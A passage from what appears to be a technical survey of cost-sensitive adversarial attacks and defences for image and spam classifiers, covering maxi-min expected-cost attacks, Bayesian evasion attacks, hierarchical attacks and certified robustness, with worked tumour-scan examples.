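The first row could be a carcinoma scan that the network classifies correctly. The attack lowers the carcinoma score and raises both benign scores, whereas a targeted attack toward the first benign class would lower the second benign score. The second row could be an ordinary benign scan, where the attack raises the carcinoma score much more than the second benign score. It does so although carcinoma is the less probable of the two, because missing a carcinoma has such a high cost.

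The third row shows what happens if the attack on the carcinoma scan overshoots. The operator would now predict benign, at a realised cost of 10, the highest in this matrix. The next step nevertheless raises the carcinoma probability and may undo the error, because the objective increases with the expected cost of the operator's choice, and the expected cost of "benign" is now fairly low under the network's probabilities.

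The attack ends at the point where all predictions have the same expected cost. In this example that point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the three cells of the simplex meet and the expected cost is 2.4. Hartnett and colleagues contrast this with the realised cost of 10 when a targeted attack makes the classifier classify a carcinoma as benign. They conclude that targeted attacks with well-chosen targets would do better if the attacker could solve both optimisation problems completely.

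At the equal-cost point, the cost of a carcinoma scan depends on the decision rule. Each benign class is twice as probable as carcinoma, so the maximum-probability rule predicts a benign class with some margin over carcinoma, and the scan costs the full 10. Under the minimum-cost rule, all three predictions tie, and a tiny further change to the image determines whether the scan costs 10 or nothing.

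The attack can also fail if the attacker assumes the wrong costs. Suppose the attacker believes that a missed carcinoma costs 10, but the operator has set the cost at 20. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the operator calculates an expected cost of 4.4 for either benign prediction and 2.4 for carcinoma, and so predicts carcinoma. The attack then causes false alarms on benign scans but no missed cancers.

### Why a weaker end point can still win

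Attacks on real networks are limited in perturbation size and number of steps, so they often stop well short of their ideal end points. Hartnett and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes make the maxi-min attack more damaging, and in their ImageNet test it raised the average cost more than targeted attacks did after ten steps.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. The carcinoma scan starts with probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and the attacker can move each logit up or down by at most s. (In a real network the attacker changes pixels, which move all the logits together.) Each attack shifts every logit in the direction indicated by that attack's gradient. The table gives the smallest s at which the classifier classifies the scan as benign.

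| Attack | Maximum-probability rule | Minimum-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi-min | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| Targeted at the first benign class | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| Targeted at the second benign class | 0.97 | 1.55 |

Under the minimum-cost rule, the maxi-min attack changes the prediction with a smaller shift than a targeted attack because it raises the probabilities of both benign classes. Probability on either class increases the expected cost of predicting carcinoma, but a targeted attack would remove probability from one of them. For example, after a shift of 1.1 the probabilities are about (0.53, 0.26, 0.21), and the expected cost is 2.32 for predicting the first benign class and 2.38 for predicting carcinoma. The maxi-min attack also avoids the risk of choosing a poor target. With two benign classes, a poor choice raises the required shift from 1.21 to 1.55, and the increase could be much larger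 with hundreds of classes.

This advantage should shrink as the attacker gets more steps or a larger perturbation. Once the scan crosses the boundary, a targeted attack keeps pushing it deeper into the benign region, while the maxi-min attack turns back. Against a maximum-probability classifier, the maxi-min attack turns back later, when the carcinoma scan is already well inside the benign region.

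Outside classification, the results in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) also suggest that attacking the cost of a decision directly is not always the best way to raise it. Farhat studied systems that predict unknown quantities, such as prices, and pass them to a program that chooses the best action. One attack increased the prediction error, and the other increased the regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one in hindsight. Regret has the same flat regions as a realised cost, so Farhat replaced it with the smooth approximation used to train each model.

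On a knapsack problem, where the program chose items within a weight limit, the models with the lowest initial regret were the most robust to the attack on predictions but the least robust to the attack on regret. The pattern reversed for models with high initial regret. On portfolio and shortest-path problems, models were mostly robust to both attacks. The comparison between models is hard to interpret because each regret attack used a different approximation, and a model may appear robust only because its approximation gives the attacker a poor gradient.

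### When the equal-cost point is the maximum

Hartnett and colleagues argue from symmetry that the maximum is at the equal-cost point, which is true for their example but not for every cost matrix.

We can prove this for the example by considering an operator who ignores the scan and predicts at random, choosing each benign class with probability 0.12 and carcinoma with probability 0.76. If the true class is carcinoma, the average cost is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. If it is either benign class, the average cost is 1 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.76, which is also 2.4. The random rule therefore has an expected cost of 2.4 at every point in the triangle. Because this is an average over the possible predictions, at least one prediction has an expected cost of 2.4 or less at each point, so the lowest expected cost is never above 2.4.

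The same proof works for other matrices if the equal-cost point lies inside the triangle and some random rule, with no negative probabilities, has the same average cost whatever the true class. With two classes and a positive cost for each error, both conditions always hold. The maximum is then exactly at the decision threshold, which is a malignancy probability of 1/11 for the 10-to-1 matrix. With three or more classes, either condition can fail:

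- The equal-cost point can lie outside the triangle. Suppose the two benign growths need very different treatments, so that confusing them costs 8, while a false alarm still costs 3 and a missed carcinoma 10. Making all three expected costs equal would require a negative carcinoma probability. The maximum is then 3, on the edge where the carcinoma probability is zero and each benign class has between 0.375 and 0.625. The minimum-cost prediction there is carcinoma, because it is the cheapest way to hedge between the benign classes. An attack that fully reached this maximum would never make a minimum-cost classifier miss a carcinoma.
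- The equal-cost point can lie inside the triangle without being the maximum. Suppose confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 4, wrongly predicting class 3 costs 3 and missing class 3 costs only 1. All the expected costs equal 1.5 at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). At (0.5, 0.5, 0), however, they are 2, 2 and 3, so the lowest is 2. The equalising rule would have to predict class 3 with a negative probability.

Hartnett and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that confusions within the benign or malignant group cost no more than a false alarm, and that a false alarm costs far less than a missed malignancy. Under those assumptions, the maximum is always at the equal-cost point. An operator whose cost matrix doesn't meet them would have to check where the maximum is.

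### Equal costs

If every error costs 1, the expected cost of predicting class A is the total probability of the other classes:

C_A = 1 − p_A

If every error has a cost of 1 and a correct prediction has a cost of 0, the prediction with the lowest expected cost is the most probable class. Its expected cost is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the highest probability, or the network's confidence. To maximise this lowest expected cost, an attack must therefore reduce the network's confidence. With K classes, it pushes the predicted probabilities towards the centre of the simplex, where every class has probability 1/K.

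Until the label changes, the equal-cost maxi-min attack takes the same steps as an untargeted cross-entropy attack. For a correctly classified scan, the untargeted attack gives the true class a weight of −(1 − p_max) and every other class k a weight of p_k. The maxi-min attack multiplies all these weights by p_max, but PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the common factor doesn't change the steps.

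The two attacks differ once a wrong class becomes the most probable. The untargeted attack keeps lowering the probability of the true class, but the maxi-min attack starts lowering the probability of that wrong class, which may restore the correct label. With equal costs, the maxi-min attack therefore has no advantage over an untargeted attack for an attacker who wants errors, so any benefit has to come from unequal costs.

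### The least favourable distribution

Statisticians studied this objective before anyone applied it to adversarial examples. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, consider a decision maker who must choose an action before learning the outcome. If the outcome has distribution P, the lowest expected loss available is

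H(P) = min_a L(P,a)

where L(P,a) is the expected loss of action a. They call H a generalised entropy, because it measures how much uncertainty P leaves for that particular decision. If the action is to state a probability for every outcome and the loss is −log of the probability given to the one that occurs, H is the familiar Shannon entropy. If the action is to name one outcome and every error costs 1, H is 1 − p_max. With a cost matrix, H is exactly the function that the maxi-min attack climbs.

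Grünwald and Dawid show that H is always concave, because the expected loss of any fixed action is linear in P and the minimum of linear functions is concave. If an attacker could change the probabilities freely, gradient ascent on H would therefore not get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. An attacker who changes pixels could still get stuck, because the probabilities are a complicated function of the image.

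The distribution that maximises H is the least favourable one for the decision maker. Grünwald and Dawid treat the problem as a game in which Nature picks a distribution from a known set and the decision maker picks an action, possibly at random. Under broad conditions, including that the set is convex, the highest entropy in the set equals the lowest worst-case loss the decision maker can achieve. In the three-class example, both are 2.4. Nature's best choice is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the decision maker's is the random rule that predicts carcinoma 76% of the time.

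Researchers also use such games to train classifiers. In *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Asif, Xing and colleagues (2015) note that minimising the actual cost-sensitive loss is generally intractable, so they instead treat properties of the training data as uncertain. "Adversarial" in their title refers to that uncertainty, not to altered inputs.

The analogy with an attack fails because nature and an attacker control different things. Nature chooses the distribution that generates the outcome, so the expected loss of 2.4 is a real average loss. An attacker changes only the probabilities that the network reports, not the patient's tumour. If an attacker made the network report (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for every scan, the output would carry no information and the operator might give every scan the same label. If 5% of the scans showed carcinoma and the rest were divided evenly between the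 benign classes, calling them all carcinoma would give an average loss of 2.85 per scan, and calling them all the first benign class would give 0.975. Both labels would give an average loss of 2.4 only if the true class frequencies were 40%, 40% and 20%.

### Shifting an expectation or a whole distribution

An attacker may want to move an expected cost to a particular value rather than make it as high as possible. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops such attacks against Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single set of weights. These models predict by averaging the outputs from many plausible sets of weights. The result is called the posterior predictive distribution, and for a classifier it is a list of class probabilities.

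Their first objective shifts an expectation:

minimise ‖E[g(x′,y)] − G*‖² over all permitted inputs x′

Here y is the outcome, g is any quantity that depends on it, and G* is the value the attacker wants. If g is the cost C(A,y), the expectation is the expected cost of predicting class A. The maxi-min attack nearly fits this form, with g as the cost of the prediction that currently has the lowest expected cost and G* set too high to reach. It fails to fit only where two predictions tie for the lowest expected cost, because the gradient formula of Arce and colleagues requires a smooth function.

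An attacker who wants the operator to miss a carcinoma could do better by shifting the expected value of a different quantity, such as the cost of predicting the first benign class minus the cost of predicting carcinoma. For the scan with probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), this expected difference is 7.1 − 0.9 = 6.2. A target of −1 would push the scan past the decision boundary and keep it there, whereas the maxi-min attack would stop at the boundary. Unlike the maxi-min attack, this one requires the attacker to know that the scan shows a carcinoma.

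With μ for the expectation of g, the gradient of the objective is 2(μ − G*) · ∇μ, where

∇μ = E[ ∇g + g · ∇log p(y|x′,γ) ]

and γ stands for the model's weights. The second term accounts for the effect of the input on how likely each outcome is. For most Bayesian models neither μ nor ∇μ has a closed form, so the attack estimates both from samples:

1. It draws several sets of weights and an outcome from each, and averages g to estimate μ.
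2. It draws a fresh batch and averages the expression in brackets to estimate ∇μ.
3. It multiplies the two estimates, moves the input a small step against the gradient, and projects it back into the permitted set.

The second batch has to be fresh because the gradient is a product of two averages. If both averages came from the same samples, their random errors would be correlated and the product would be biased.

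The second objective moves the whole distribution towards one that the attacker has chosen, π_A:

minimise KL( π_A ‖ p(y|x′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to outcomes that π_A makes likely. For a single network, each step changes the logit of class k with weight π_A(k) − p_k, the desired probability minus the current one. If π_A puts all its probability on one class, this is the cross-entropy attack. If π_A is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the attack moves toward the maxi-min end point without switching between classes. Starting from the carcinoma scan, its first step has weights of +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5.

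For a Bayesian model this gradient is harder to estimate, since it contains a ratio of two averages over the weights:

−E_y{ E_γ[∇p(y|x′,γ)] / E_γ[p(y|x′,γ)] }

with y drawn from π_A. Estimating the top and bottom from a finite sample and dividing gives a biased answer, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The bias disappears only as the sample grows without limit. Arce and colleagues remove it with a method called multi-level Monte Carlo. They write the infinite-sample answer as the estimate from a small sample plus an endless series of corrections, each from a sample twice as large as the last. The attack picks a few corrections at random and divides each by its probability of selection, so that the result is right on average. To compute one correction it might draw eight sets of weights, estimate the ratio from all eight, and subtract the mean of the estimates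 from the two halves.

Larger samples take more computation, but the attack picks them less often. If it picks level ℓ with probability proportional to 2^(−τℓ), the average number of draws is finite for any τ above 1. At τ = 1.5, each correction needs on average about 2.2 times as many draws as the smallest sample.

For their classification experiments, Arce and colleagues used a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST digits. Such a network should be uncertain about images that are not digits, so they also tested it on letters and recorded the Shannon entropy of its predictions. Before the attack, entropy was mostly low for digits and higher for letters.

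They then used both objectives to make digits look uncertain and letters look certain. With a total pixel change (the square root of the summed squared changes) of at most 0.5, the attack raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder. Attacking the whole distribution worked better than attacking an expectation on digits, and about equally well on letters. The attack also sharply reduced accuracy among the lowest-entropy predictions, whichever cut-off an operator used to select them.

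Raising uncertainty is still a poor way to cause wrong labels, as the analysis of equal costs would predict. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a convolutional Bayesian network on MNIST, limiting pixel change to 2 on the same measure. The network's accuracy was 96% on clean images, 89% under an attack that maximised entropy and 6% under ordinary PGD. Under a mixed attack, with 25 steps of PGD and 25 of entropy maximisation, it was 53%. The entropy steps probably returned many images to their correct labels.

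In the clearest example of an attack on expected utility, Arce and colleagues imagine a winery that reports eleven chemical measurements to a rating agency. The agency predicts the wine's quality with a Bayesian network and values the bottle accordingly. With the true measurements, the expected profit was about 1.4. An attack with a limit of 0.5 raised it to the target of 3.

The paper describes the false measurements as indistinguishable in routine checks, but its figures cast doubt on this. One wine's original scaled measurements ranged from 0.006 to 0.482. Even with a tighter limit of 0.3, the attack lowered the smallest from 0.006 to −0.127. If the scale starts at zero, as these values suggest, an agency could easily notice a negative number.

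The attacks also worked with partial knowledge. An attacker who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well on the wine's expected value as one with full access. The typical distance from the target value of 3 was 0.43 with only the seven most informative measurements, and 1.36 with only the seven least informative. These results may not generalise. In a simple simulated regression, Arce and colleagues found no successful attack on the whole distribution when the attacker's data and prior assumptions both differed from those of the target model. They suggest that such an attacker should average over several candidate models, weighted by plausibility.

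### Attackers who are unsure of the classifier

The maxi-min attack treats the attacker's gain as equal to the operator's loss, but many attackers have other interests. Someone seeking an insurance payment might want a benign scan classified as malignant, even though the operator assigns that error a relatively low cost. The idea of an attacker with explicit utilities predates the work of Hartnett and colleagues, who believed they were the first to consider attacks designed to maximise the cost directly.

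In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which each side has its own utility. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), the adversary's payoff is the utility of the resulting classification minus the cost of changing the input, and the classifier's payoff is its own utility minus the cost of measuring the input's features. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knew all of the other's parameters, and acknowledged that this was a very strong assumption.

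Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, dropped it. They used adversarial risk analysis, an approach that supports one decision maker and treats the opponent's choices as uncertain. Their attacker has a malicious input, such as a spam email, and considers a set of possible changes a. For each one the attacker estimates the probability q(a) that the classifier will catch the altered input, and chooses the change with the highest expected utility:

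maximise q(a) · u(caught, a) + [1 − q(a)] · u(missed, a)

The attacker may be very unsure of the true probability of being caught, but only the average estimate, q(a), matters because expected utility is linear in that probability. The utilities include the cost of making the change.

In the tumour case, an attacker might not know whether the operator assigns a missed carcinoma a cost of 10 or 20. With only carcinoma and one benign class, the attacker has to push the carcinoma probability below 0.23 in the first case and below 0.13 in the second. Suppose a missed cancer is worth 10 to the attacker, and the larger change carries an extra penalty of 2 because someone may notice it. If the attacker is 70% sure that the operator uses the lower cost, the larger change is better, with an expected utility of 8 against 7 for the smaller one. At 90%, the smaller change is better, by 9 to 8. The maxi-min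 attack cannot make this trade-off because it assumes one known cost matrix and no penalty for changes within the limit.

Naveiro and colleagues designed their method for the defender, who must work backwards from the altered input. The defender does not know the attacker's utilities or beliefs, so the method draws many plausible versions of both and finds the best attack for each draw. It estimates the probability that the attacker would use a particular attack as the share of draws in which that attack is best. When an email arrives, the classifier weights every original message that could have led to it by the probability of the necessary change, then chooses the label with the highest expected utility.

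They tested this classifier, called ACRA, against naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that does not account for attackers. On 4,601 emails from the UCI repository, where a spammer could add at most one word, ACRA was 91.9% accurate and naive Bayes was 76.1% accurate. (The paper lists a false-alarm rate of 68% for naive Bayes, but the accuracy and the miss rate imply about 6.8%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) The table shows the results when the spammer could add two words, with ACRA using a faster, approximate version of the calculation.

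| Dataset | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam let through, naive Bayes | Spam let through, ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

The main one-word experiment favoured ACRA because the defender's guesses about the attacker centred on the true values. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also varied the attacker's beliefs about being caught. ACRA did about as well as a classifier that assumed full mutual knowledge when the attacker behaved as expected, and better when the attacker's beliefs were far from what the defender had assumed. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. The researchers did not test mistakes about the attacker's utilities in the same way.

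This method is hard to apply to images. It handles two classes and needs a model of how likely each possible input is, and the number of ways to alter an email already doubles with each word added to the vocabulary. In their later work on Bayesian networks, Arce and colleagues still account for uncertainty about the attacker, but do the calculation during training. Of the versions trained this way, the most robust to ordinary PGD learns from a random mixture of attacks. On the MNIST test above, it kept 70% accuracy under PGD, compared with 14% for a network trained on a single one-step attack.

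Part of that gap may reflect a weak comparison, since training on one-step attacks prepares a model poorly for 50 steps of PGD. But adding random noise to the one-step attack during training raised accuracy from 14% to 67%, so most of the improvement came without a stronger or more varied attack. The experiment gave every error the same weight, and Arce and colleagues leave extending robust predictions to robust decisions for future work.

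## Attacks aimed at the costliest reachable error

### The worst-case cost

An attacker who knows the diagnosis and wants to do as much harm as possible cares only about which label the classifier finally gives. Write d(x) for the class that the classifier predicts for input x, under whichever decision rule the operator uses. The worst-case cost of a scan x with true class y is

W(x, y) = max C(d(x+δ), y) over all δ in Δ

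A class is reachable if some permitted perturbation makes the classifier predict it, so the worst-case cost is the highest cost among the reachable classes.

Unlike the expected cost, the worst-case cost depends on the true class, so an evaluator can measure it only on labelled scans. It does not depend on confidence, so a carcinoma labelled benign at 51% confidence has the same cost as one labelled benign at 99%. Dividing the logits by a temperature can change the worst-case cost only under the minimum-cost rule, where it can change which classes the attack can reach.

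Suppose the classifier distinguishes four classes, and the scan shows a carcinoma. As in the earlier calculation, the attacker can move each logit up or down by at most s, and so can close a gap of 2s by raising the target's logit and lowering the others. The last column gives the shift at which each class becomes reachable under the maximum-probability rule.

| Class | Probability | Cost if predicted | Logit gap to carcinoma | Shift needed |
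|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma (true class) | 0.70 | 0 | | |
| Another malignant tumour | 0.20 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Benign growth that needs follow-up | 0.08 | 6 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Harmless growth | 0.02 | 10 | 3.56 | 1.78 |

If the limit is s = 1.2, the worst-case cost is 6, which an attacker can reach only by targeting the follow-up class. An untargeted attack would lower the carcinoma logit and raise the other three, and the classifier would predict the other malignant tumour, at a cost of 2. An attack targeting "harmless", the costliest label, would leave the prediction at carcinoma, at a cost of 0.

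### Searching target by target

The direct way to look for the costliest reachable error is to try the targets one at a time:

1. List the wrong classes in descending order of C(A,y).
2. Run a targeted attack on the first class in the list, from several random starting points.
3. Apply the operator's decision rule to the altered scan. If it gives the target, stop, because no remaining class costs more. If it gives some other wrong class, keep that result as a fallback.
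4. Otherwise move to the next class, and stop once the remaining classes cost no more than the fallback.

The cost that the search finds is a lower bound on W, and finding it can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes and ten PGD steps per target, one image may need 9,990 gradient computations, compared with ten for a single target. The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet may need almost 500 million, before any restarts. Robust networks take the longest because most of the targeted attacks fail.

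In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran a search of this kind on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They counted only errors that cross from one group to another, such as mistaking a fish for a truck. In effect, their cost matrix has a 1 for every such error and a 0 for every error within a group, so each image has 95 possible targets. The search takes a lot of computation, so they ran it on only 1,000 test images, but they ran ordinary untargeted PGD on the whole test set. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 still chose the right group under each attack, with 20 steps and ε = 8/255.

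| How the network was trained | Untargeted PGD | Target-by-target search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Images attacked without a target | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Images attacked towards other groups | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| TRADES | 41.5% | 30.0% |

Untargeted PGD made the ordinary network mislabel virtually every image, yet a quarter of the wrong labels were in the right group, even though that group contains only 4 of the 99 wrong classes. Training on attacks towards other groups looks better than standard adversarial training under untargeted PGD, but worse under the search for the costliest reachable error.

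A failed search does not establish the worst-case cost, because PGD can miss a perturbation that works. This happened in Ma and colleagues' tests of their proposed defence, which uses one network to choose the group and 20 others to choose the class within it. When they trained these networks on ordinary images, a search with 200 steps per target failed on 3.3% of the test images, but a 20-step attack on the group-choosing network alone succeeded on all of them.

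The search can also fail because its objective does not match the decision rule. For the three-class carcinoma scan in the previous section, a minimum-cost classifier misses the cancer once the logits can shift by 1.08, but an attack that maximises one benign probability needs a shift of at least 1.21. At a limit of 1.15, a search with that objective would report a cost of 0, although the worst-case cost is 10. Against the minimum-cost rule, an attacker who targets class A should instead maximise

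min_{B≠A} C_B(x+δ) − C_A(x+δ)

which is positive exactly when A is the cheapest prediction.

Ma and colleagues' defence brings only a tiny improvement under their strongest search, although they describe the improvement as significant. With standard adversarial training, the defended network kept 24.4% of images in the right group and a single ResNet-50 kept 24.0%, a difference of four images out of 1,000. With TRADES, the figures were 28.9% and 28.8%, a difference of one image.

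### Attacks based on a class hierarchy

When many wrong classes are about equally harmful, an attacker can combine them into one objective instead of looping over them. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) did this, using a taxonomic tree to measure the severity of each error. Its dataset, iNaturalist-H, contains photographs of 1,010 species of animals and plants, arranged by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The hierarchical distance between two species is the height of their lowest common ancestor. It is 1 for two species in the same genus, 2 for two in the same family but different genera, and 7 for two in different kingdoms.

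Using this distance as a cost matrix means that nobody has to choose the numbers. But the distance is symmetric, so it could not represent one error in the tumour case as worse than the reverse error. Biological distance also does not always track harm, since a poisonous mushroom may be closely related to an edible one.

Two of the three attacks maximise a cross-entropy loss over a restricted set of classes S, which always includes the true class y:

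ℓ(x) = −log[ exp(z_y) / Σ_{j∈S} exp(z_j) ]

- The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) at height h puts into S only classes at a distance of h or less. It looks for mild errors.
- The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) uses only classes at a distance of h or more, along with y. At h = 1 this includes every class, so the attack is ordinary untargeted PGD.
- The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) treats each branch of the tree at height h as a single class and lowers the probability of the branch that contains the true species.

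The probability of a branch is the sum of its species' probabilities. To save time, NHA uses the highest logit in each branch as that branch's score. The exact score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the branch's logits, which exceeds the highest logit by at most log n for a branch with n species.

GHA leaves the close relatives of the true species out of its loss, so one of them can become the prediction. NHA includes close relatives in the branch it attacks and lowers a relative's logit as soon as it is the highest in that branch. In the tumour example, NHA would treat the two malignant classes as one branch, so it would continue the attack if the prediction only changed from one malignant class to the other.

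Jeanneret and colleagues tested the attacks, using 50 PGD steps, on ResNet-18 networks they had trained on attacked images. They measured accuracy under attack and the average mistake, which is the mean hierarchical distance over all misclassified images. NHA raised the average mistake by 0.86 to 1.67 compared with PGD, depending on the height, but caused fewer errors. LHA did the reverse. At heights 5 and 6, it even lowered accuracy more than PGD did, by 0.05 and 0.09 percentage points. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute this to unhelpful gradients from distant classes.

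An attack can have a high average mistake even if it causes only a few errors, as long as they are severe. Multiplying the average mistake by the error rate accounts for this and gives the mean realised cost per image, with distance as the cost. The table gives this cost for PGD and for a version of AutoAttack that includes NHA at height 3.

| ε | PGD: accuracy | PGD: average mistake | PGD: cost per image | With NHA: accuracy | With NHA: average mistake | With NHA: cost per image |
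|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.3% | 3.20 | 2.81 | 16.7% | 4.32 | 3.60 |
| 6/255 | 7.1% | 3.44 | 3.19 | 9.2% | 4.63 | 4.20 |
| 8/255 | 4.3% | 3.71 | 3.55 | 5.0% | 4.92 | 4.68 |

The hierarchical attack leaves more images correctly labelled but still raises the total cost by 28% to 32%. This result is only a lower bound on the average worst-case cost, because NHA targets any species outside the true order, not necessarily the most distant one.

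As a defence, Jeanneret and colleagues trained networks on coarse labels first and finer ones later. At matched settings and ε = 4/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from 11.1% to 12.2% and lowered the average mistake from 3.25 to 3.01. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 29.6% to 34.1%, so part of the benefit comes from a better classifier.

*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) extends the idea to ImageNet classifiers that predict a broad category before a specific label. In one example, the attack changed "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from a car to the person inside it. Some distant labels may therefore be easy to reach because the photograph contains a second object.

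*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) studies networks that classify an image by matching it to written labels. Earlier training methods made these networks robust for specific labels, such as "kit fox", but not for broader categories. Attacks on the broader categories often changed the specific label as well. An operator who tests only the specific labels could therefore overestimate the network's protection against severe errors.

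*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses class distance to adjust the perturbation set instead of the misclassification cost. It assigns a lower threat level to changes towards semantically distant classes, so a fixed threat limit permits larger changes in those directions. A network that confuses an English foxhound with a fire engine gets a lower robustness score than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound. This penalises severe errors without a cost matrix, but the score no longer measures robustness to an attacker with one fixed pixel limit.

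### Upper bounds on the worst-case cost

To show that an attacker cannot cause a costly error, an evaluator needs a proof that covers every permitted perturbation. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, built such proofs on a method by Wong and Kolter. The set of logits that an attacker can produce has a complicated shape because many of the network's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Wong and Kolter's method relaxes each unit to allow a triangle of possible input-output pairs, which gives a larger but convex set that contains every reachable output. For each wrong class A, the method then computes a lower bound J_A(x) on z_y − z_A over this set. If J_A(x) is zero or more, no permitted perturbation can raise A's logit above the true class's.

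Zhang and Evans index their cost matrix from the true class to the predicted class, so their C_jk is C(k,j) here. In the notation used here, they define two measures over the images whose true class has at least one costly error:

- The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images for which J_A(x) < 0 for some class A with C(A,y) > 0.
- The robust cost is the average over these images of Σ_A C(A,y) · 1[J_A(x) < 0], where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

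The robust cost adds up every error that the method cannot rule out, although an attacker can cause only one error per image. It is therefore at least as high as the average worst-case cost, and often higher. Suppose the method rules out "harmless" for the carcinoma scan but neither of the other two wrong labels. The robust cost is then 6 + 2 = 8, but the attacker can cause a cost of at most 6. Replacing the sum with a maximum would give a tighter bound from the same computation.

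During training, Zhang and Evans add a penalty to the usual loss for each costly error that is not safely ruled out:

log[ 1 + Σ_A C(A,y) · exp(−J_A(x)) ]

They compared the result with a network trained to resist all errors equally. The table gives the cost-sensitive robust error for some of their tests, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Errors that carry a cost | Equal treatment | Cost-sensitive training |
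|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| MNIST: any odd digit misread | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10: frog labelled as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10: dog labelled as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |

The gains shrink as more kinds of error are penalized. Error on clean images stayed close to the 3.4% baseline on MNIST and fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6% on CIFAR-10, since training no longer required robustness to every possible misclassification.

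Zhang and Evans also tested graded costs, loosely modelled on cheque forgery. They set the cost of misreading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 7 had a cost of 36. Training with these costs lowered the robust cost from 2.25 to 0.95. On CIFAR-10, they set the cost of mistaking a vehicle for an animal at ten times that of mistaking it for another vehicle, and the robust cost fell from 4.18 to 3.10.

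Weighting the ordinary training loss by cost would probably not have worked. Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* that a large network can fit its training images perfectly, which leaves no training errors to weight. They took an MNIST network with 100% training accuracy and trained it further to avoid one specific confusion, repeating this for all 90 pairs of digits. The targeted confusions became no rarer on test images. Their method instead trains the network on targeted adversarial examples for each pair of classes, weighted by cost. They aim to reduce natural errors, such as mistaking one medicine for another, with no attacker involved.

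In *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021) combine a cost matrix with adversarial training to protect chosen classes from attack, though neither method guarantees that protection. They accept that accuracy on other classes may suffer.

### Randomised smoothing with costs

Zhang and Evans acknowledged that their guarantees were feasible only for toy models. In 2019, Hartnett and colleagues suggested adding costs to randomised smoothing, a newer technique that works on larger networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues did so in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

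A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and predicts the most common label. Let h_k be the share of copies labelled k. A small change to the image can alter these shares only by a limited amount, so a class with a small share cannot suddenly win. Xin and colleagues calculate how large a change a particular wrong class A would need:

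r_A = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(h_y) − Φ⁻¹(h_A) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the formula applies when the smoothed classifier is right on the clean image. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. No perturbation smaller than r_A can make the smoothed classifier predict A. The ordinary certified radius is the smallest r_A over all wrong classes. The cost-sensitive radius is the smallest r_A over only the costly wrong classes, so it is never smaller than the ordinary radius.

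Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of the carcinoma scan split in the same proportions as the probabilities in the earlier table. The radii are then 0.34 for the other malignant tumour, 0.48 for the follow-up class and 0.64 for "harmless". The ordinary radius is the smallest of these, 0.34. If the operator cares only about the two benign labels, the guarantee extends to 0.48. With a perturbation limit of 0.5, the worst-case cost is at most 6.

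Computing the exact shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so Xin and colleagues use a finite sample to estimate a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share and an upper bound on each costly class's share. The standard method estimates only the winning share and assumes that one other class gets the whole remainder, which is too pessimistic when several classes split it. Xin and colleagues' algorithm computes a radius with each method and reports the larger. If each radius is valid with probability 1 − α, the larger is valid with probability at least 1 − 1.5α.

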